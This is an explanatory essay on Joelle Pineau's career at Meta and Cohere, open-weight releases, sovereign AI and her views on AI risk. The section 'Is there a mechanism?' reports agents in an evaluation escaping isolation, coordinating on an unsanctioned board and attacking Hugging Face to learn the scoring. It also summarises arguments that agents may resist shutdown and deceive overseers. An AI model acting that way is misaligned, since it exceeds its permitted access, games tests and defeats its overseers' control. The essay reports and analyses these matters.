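LLaMA's research-only licence gave Meta little control over the model. About a week after the release, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise the release and ask how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse. A month later, Meta released Llama 2 on much broader terms.

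Both sides can cite the leak. It showed that approving applicants one by one does not keep a model among researchers, so a lab should treat even a restricted release as permanent. Supporters of openness could reply that the restrictions mostly burdened honest users, since anyone willing to ignore the licence already had the model. That reply is reasonable for a model whose misuse would do limited harm, but much weaker for one so dangerous that a single leak would be enough to cause serious damage.

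The Open Source Initiative had a different complaint, that Meta should not call Llama 2 open source because its licence discriminates against some users and restricts some uses. Meta answered that older definitions of open source do not fit AI and that no single definition exists. The Open Source Initiative has the better case on the term, because "open source" included the freedom to use software for any purpose long before Llama. The difference matters in practice because a business that builds on Llama must follow Meta's terms. ABC News' *Meta's head of AI research stepping down* put "open-source" in quotation marks when it described Pineau as the public face of Meta's approach.

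### The voice model that FAIR withheld

Pineau thought some models should not be released. She told University Affairs about a text-to-speech model, which she did not name, that could reproduce a person's voice from a single sample. It could help someone who had lost their voice, but also a fraudster impersonating a relative on the telephone. She said FAIR kept it private because the risk was too high and "impossible to reliably mitigate". At the time, there was no mechanism, such as watermarking, for authenticating synthetic voices.

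An audio watermark is a signal that listeners cannot hear but a detector can recognise. It would let a bank or a telephone company identify a fake voice even if it sounded perfect. But a watermark protects much less when a model is openly released than when it runs only on the company's servers. If separate code adds the mark after the model has produced the audio, anyone running the model can delete that code. To prevent this, the model would have to learn to produce the mark, and the mark would have to survive further training and edits to the recording. A working watermark might therefore have justified offering the voice model as an online service, but not releasing its weights.

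FAIR's release of language models is harder to reconcile with the same reasoning. Nobody had a dependable way to watermark text either, and Pineau listed misinformation among the risks her teams assessed. They also asked whether a model could disclose confidential information or help someone invent chemical or biological weapons. The difference is probably the amount of added harm. People can already write misleading text without a language model, but few could convincingly copy a stranger's voice from one recording. This distinction is defensible, but it depends on someone's judgement of how much harm is acceptable, and Meta made that judgement in both cases.

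The example shows that Pineau's support for openness had a limit in practice. FAIR gave up the benefits of releasing an advanced model because it could not control a specific misuse. But this is only one case, and her brief account of it gives no threshold that another lab could apply to its own models.

### Departure

Pineau announced in a LinkedIn post on 1 April 2025 that her last day at Meta would be 30 May. In the post, quoted by TipRanks, she wrote that the race for AI was accelerating and that it was time to "create space for others to pursue the work". In a statement reproduced in Maginative's *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure*, Meta thanked her and called her "an important voice for open source".

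She told Goldman that month that she remained enthusiastic about Meta's AI strategy and that the time was right for her to refocus her energy. In the later University Affairs interview, she said that after eight years she had taken her work as far as she could, and that as the US political climate shifted, she wanted to contribute to Canada's digital sovereignty and its future in AI.

The two explanations are compatible, but she did not mention the political one in her April statements. She was still a Meta executive then and may have preferred not to raise it. The idea of working on Canadian sovereignty may also have become clearer after she left. When she spoke to University Affairs, she was still deciding whether to run a lab full-time again or start something new.

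Some former colleagues saw her exit as a sign of deeper trouble. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, many of whom thought FAIR had been declining for years, and one said it had been "dying a slow death". The former employees said Meta had shifted resources from exploratory research to products, and that FAIR received less computing power than the generative AI teams. More than half of the original LLaMA paper's 14 authors had left Meta within six months of its publication. Some of FAIR's Llama researchers reportedly left after an internal fight over computing resources, and two departing researchers co-founded the French company Mistral AI.

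Meta replied that its commitment to FAIR remained strong and that closer work between FAIR and GenAI allowed faster decisions. It would not comment on how it divided its computing power. LeCun, who led the lab temporarily after Pineau's announcement, called the change "a new beginning". He argued that a separate product group freed FAIR to pursue long-term research on machines that understand the world, reason and plan. Pineau also said that exploratory research still had strong support.

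Former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, and Meta had an obvious reason to reassure its researchers. The departures and the transfer of Llama to GenAI still support the claim that FAIR had lost influence, though they don't show whether that was a mistake. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR, called a return to product building a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose own team had been laid off, said companies that want fundamental research should give universities money without conditions.

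### FAIR and Meta's open models since her exit

Robert Fergus, who had returned from Google DeepMind that spring, took over FAIR. He kept the post in August 2025 when Meta divided its AI work into four teams, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. FAIR was to develop ideas that could later go into larger models, while a small new team, TBD Lab, concentrated on the large models. Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, now led the division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun had to report to him, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*.

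LeCun's "new beginning" looked less likely over the following months. In October 2025, Meta confirmed plans to cut around 600 AI jobs, as Roth reported for The Verge. The cuts affected FAIR as well as the product and infrastructure teams, while TBD Lab continued to hire. News broke in November that LeCun was leaving, and Fortune (2025) discussed his departure in the context of sweeping changes in Meta's AI strategy.

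In June 2026 Meta appointed Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as vice-president of AI research. Pineau had held the same title, but the job was different. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* that Song joined Meta Superintelligence Labs with the team from Virtue AI, a security start-up she had co-founded, to strengthen the safety of Meta's AI agents. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up. A spokesman attributed the split to clashing work styles and said Meta remained focused on AI safety. Song had arrived with that group, so her appointment appears to have ended too.

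Meta also stopped its open releases for a time. Its newer Muse models were at first available only through its own services, but on 15 October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026) described this as a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and is built for programming and other long tasks. Two high-end desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory can run it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

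Muse Spark Open has a licence with limited commercial terms, so it sits on the same step of the scale as Llama 2. Meta now calls such a model "open-weight", which is more accurate than the term it used for Llama. Meta acknowledged that open weights carry their own risks and gave the model additional safety training before release, but people who download the model can still try to train those safeguards away. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

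## Chief AI officer at Cohere and her views on AI risk

Pineau joined Cohere in August 2025 as its first chief AI officer. Hemmadi reported that she would lead research to improve the company's models, advise on new products and oversee Cohere Labs, while continuing to work from Montreal. The podcast Pioneers of AI, which interviewed her in early 2026, lists product strategy among her responsibilities, so her role in products may have grown beyond advising.

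She told Hemmadi that she had other offers. She chose Cohere because its business applications interested her and it was one of the few companies able to train large models. She also wanted Canada to have more companies with influence abroad. Zuckerberg was then hiring a team to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches and then surpasses human abilities, while Cohere's founders said they were not trying to build it. Pineau thought this made little difference to the research, because a company has to solve similar problems in scaling models, training them by reinforcement learning and extending them to new languages whether or not it wants to build superintelligence.

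Cohere Labs, the company's non-profit research arm, publishes much of its work. Its head, Sara Hooker, announced her departure in the week of Pineau's appointment. The lab's best-known project is Aya, a family of multilingual models developed with a large outside community. Pineau said on Pioneers of AI that Aya began with the researchers' interest in widening access to language models, and that nobody in sales had asked for it. It later helped Cohere find customers in Korea and Japan.

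### What Cohere sells

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, co-founded the company in Toronto in 2019. It sells mainly to banks, telephone companies, health care providers and governments, which often have legal duties to protect their data. Its main product, North, lets employees build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using the organisation's own documents and software. Pineau compares Cohere's models to an engine and North to the vehicle around it. Customers can run both the models and North on their own computers, so their data never reaches Cohere.

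According to Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026), Cohere completed the first close of its latest funding round on 29 October 2026 and aims to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. In September, Cohere signed an agreement to combine with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval.

When Pineau arrived, Cohere was selling the Command A language models, along with Embed 4 and Rerank 3.5, which help agents search a customer's documents. Cohere has since released Embed 5, Rerank 5 and a second version of North. It has also released North Mini Code, which Pineau discussed on the podcast AI Inside in June 2026, and Command A+, its largest model as of August 2026.

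AI Inside calls North Mini Code "open-source", and Khalid's 2026 TIME profile of Pineau uses the same term for Command A+. Pineau uses the term more strictly, and told Pioneers of AI that it means sharing everything needed to reproduce a result. By that definition, downloadable weights alone would not make either model open source.

Pineau's team judges a new model with three groups of tests. The team uses older benchmarks, which a good model should still pass, to check that nothing has got worse. A second group, drawn partly from customers' work, is just beyond what the models can do and guides development. In the third group, people use the models and compare them. Pineau said customers often care about different tasks from those that attract public attention, such as mathematics olympiads, but that tuning a model only to customers' tests would make it less general. A task makes a good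 test if the customer can say in advance what counts as finishing it and what counts as doing it well.

Such tests can miss regional ways of speaking. In May 2026, Mila (2026) and Cohere announced plans to study how well models handle Quebec French and its cultural context. Pineau is also an academic member of Mila.

The University of Ottawa gave her an honorary doctorate in 2026, and in August TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Khalid's profile discloses that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns TIME, is an investor in Cohere.

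### Four kinds of control

Cohere markets its products as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can run without depending on a foreign or outside provider. The term covers several kinds of control, and a customer can have one without the others.

| Control over | What it secures | What may still depend on others |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The customer can keep running the model if its developer withdraws it | New versions and corrections |
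| Data | Outsiders cannot read the customer's documents and requests | Whether the model stays available |
| Computers | No outside company can switch the machines off | Replacement chips and electricity |
| Jurisdiction | No foreign government can give orders to the customer or its supplier | Foreign rules on imported parts |

For example, a Canadian hospital that rents servers in Toronto from an American company keeps its data in Canada, but its supplier must still obey US law. If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would control the weights, the data and the computers, though it would probably still need American chips.

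Pineau has used the idea of sovereignty in two senses. In the 2025 interview with University Affairs, before she joined Cohere, she was talking about Canada, where academics had to share a limited number of federal supercomputers or pay for cloud services abroad, and where there was no national strategy for sharing data. By early 2026 she was speaking about companies and individuals too, and described sovereignty as having "some control over your technology". Cohere can sell companies that kind of control, but the shortage of public supercomputers and the lack of a data strategy need government action.

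### The June 2026 withdrawal

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but the company believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off every customer that day because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

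Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

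Pineau discussed the withdrawal on AI Inside within days. In August she told TIME that anyone using a third party's model in the cloud could lose it through a price rise, a technical failure or a dispute with a government. When that happens, she said, "suddenly a critical part of your infrastructure gets shut off".

Suppose one Toronto bank had built its customer service on Fable 5, accessed over the internet, and another had built its own on a Cohere model running on the bank's servers. On the evening of 12 June, the first bank's service would have stopped unless its engineers had prepared a substitute. The second bank's service would have continued, because the bank already had everything it needed to run the model, namely the weights and the computers. That bank would also have kept any adjustments to the model and the connections to its own software.

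The second bank would still have needed suppliers, though less often. Chips wear out, and the bank would want security fixes, newer models and technical support. These needs would not have mattered much in an interruption of less than three weeks, but they would in a ban lasting years. Pineau's argument is therefore strongest for sudden interruptions.

Owning the machines does not remove legal risk either. A government can forbid people to use a model as well as forbid a company to supply it, and a bank with a New York branch must obey US law there. Cohere is also exposed to US decisions. Its joint announcement with Mila listed San Francisco as a second headquarters, its investors include the American chipmaker Nvidia, and it is seeking US government customers. The Canadian government has promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere on conditions that include keeping its headquarters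 and incorporation in Canada, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cohere lève jusqu'à 7 Md$ canadien pour accélérer dans l'IA souveraine*. That gives Canadian customers more assurance about jurisdiction, but a Korean customer would still depend on a foreign supplier.

Keeping a second cloud model ready is a cheaper precaution. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. But another American provider may face pressure from the same government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. A customer that cannot tolerate an interruption is better off with a backup model on its own machines, even if it mostly uses a stronger cloud model.

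The same independence makes it harder to respond to a dangerous model, because copies are hard to recall, as with LLaMA. The government could cut off Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it centrally. That is an advantage only if the order was justified. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen exposed only a few vulnerabilities that were minor, already known, and possible to find with other public models.

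Cohere sells the independence from US technology that Pineau recommends. She told AFP in May 2026 that some customers feared "getting locked out of US tech solutions" and that Cohere was happy to offer an alternative (*Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, The Star). Her commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not explain where the argument came from, since she was already warning about dependence on the United States before Cohere hired her. A month after the AFP interview, customers were locked out in much the way she had described.

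### Her argument about AI risk

Pineau takes the risk of losing access to AI seriously, but she is sceptical of warnings that people will lose control of it. Her fullest statement is again the University Affairs interview of 2025, where her argument had four premises:

- **Mechanism.** There was "at present" no realistic mechanism that made AI domination of humanity the most likely outcome.
- **Growth.** Such scenarios assume continuing exponential growth, which is very rare in the physical world.
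- **Energy.** Data centres use enormous amounts of energy, and it was not clear that there would be enough to sustain that growth.
- **Present risks.** AI already carries real risks, and developers should measure and reduce them.

She added that frightening people without giving them the knowledge or means to respond is counterproductive. She compared this to fear of vaccines, which has helped preventable diseases such as measles return. The comparison works only if fear of AI is unfounded, as fear of vaccines is, so it depends on her other premises.

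In the early 2026 podcast she said that however much a company tests a model internally, it discovers how people will misuse it only after releasing it at scale. To find present risks, she therefore favoured releasing models "early and often", while the lessons could still shape the safeguards. This works best when the early harms are small and developers can correct them. Her decision at Meta to withhold a voice-cloning model suggests that she accepts an exception when developers cannot correct the harm.

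By May 2026 she was focusing more on the concerns of Cohere's customers. She told AFP that some people had "made people scared of AI as opposed to really understanding the real risks", which she listed as workforce disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security. She said Cohere's slogan was "ROI over AGI", where ROI means return on investment. However, she had earlier said that companies face similar research problems whether or not they want superintelligence. The slogan describes Cohere's goals and does not limit what its models might become able to do. Her August comments to TIME were about dependence on suppliers and did not revisit the argument about domination.

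### Is there a mechanism?

Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, and his colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that current training methods can produce agents with goals their developers did not intend. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve the goal. If it can also deceive people, they may be unable to correct it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the companies building the most advanced models.

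Bengio's argument bears directly on Pineau's premise about mechanisms, but the two are partly answering different questions. She denied that domination was the most likely outcome, while he argues for precaution, which can be sensible even when the outcome is unlikely. Pineau's doctoral field deals with such choices. In the tiger problem, even an 85% chance that a door was safe did not justify opening it, because the penalty for a mistake was so large. Someone who accepts her premise could therefore still support strong precautions against losing control of AI. To reject those precautions, Pineau would also need to show that the probability of losing control is very small, or that the precautions would be too burdensome or would not work.

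The discussion gained some evidence in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

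The break-in shows that agents can get around their isolation, cooperate in large numbers and attack an outside organisation without anyone telling them to. These are all steps in the kind of mechanism Bengio describes. But the agents apparently broke in to get information about a test, and nothing in METR's finding suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power. The incident therefore weakens the claim that no realistic mechanism exists, but it does not show that domination is likely.

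It also supports her premise about present risks, since infrastructure security was on her May list. She had even suggested what form the problem might take when she spoke to Pioneers of AI about OpenClaw, a consumer agent that spread quickly in early 2026. She said developers usually imagine one agent acting in a static world, but many agents might negotiate with each other or pass work around, and she wanted researchers to study what social norms such networks need. Her example of what could go wrong was a group of self-driving cars stuck circling in a car park. The July agents did something considerably more harmful, and their developer had meant to keep them isolated.

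### Growth and energy

Two reports from late 2026 offer evidence on whether growth will continue. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

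Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is better evidence for Pineau's view, because it suggests that human work can remain a bottleneck even when AI writes most of the code. DeepMind's position has since become less clear. The News International reported on 29 November that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

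The METR estimate is stronger evidence against her premise about growth than the Google DeepMind report is for it. Even in the October report, Google DeepMind's internal measure of capability was still rising at a steady rate. Neither report can show how long progress will last. Pineau is right that exponential growth in the physical world eventually meets a limit, but a system could become capable enough to be dangerous before then, and her argument gives no reason to expect the limit to come first.

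Pineau has suggested energy as that limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, the same power supply can train two such models or one more capable model. An electricity shortage would then slow progress less than a simple projection of data centre growth suggests.

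Energy still matters in Kaplan's account. He called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to find better algorithms. Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of one of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, partly to more computing power. Energy could therefore still slow progress, as Pineau said, but it is now a weaker reason to dismiss the scenarios she was criticising.

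### Who should manage the risks

Pineau's remaining premise is that developers should measure and reduce present risks. This is the least disputed of her premises, but it does not settle who should decide whether developers have done enough. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic said it would give the US government early access to new models for testing. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

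Gomez has objected to leaving such decisions to a few companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to relax antitrust rules so that AI companies could work together on safety. At an investment summit in Toronto on 15 September 2026, Gomez said people should be on alert whenever a chief executive asks to loosen those rules in his own favour. He accepted that the risks were real but did not want "a small group of Silicon Valley companies" to dictate how the world protects itself, according to Le Journal de Joliette's French-language article *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA*. These were Gomez's remarks, not Pineau's, and he too has a commercial interest, because Cohere competes with the companies that would write the rules.
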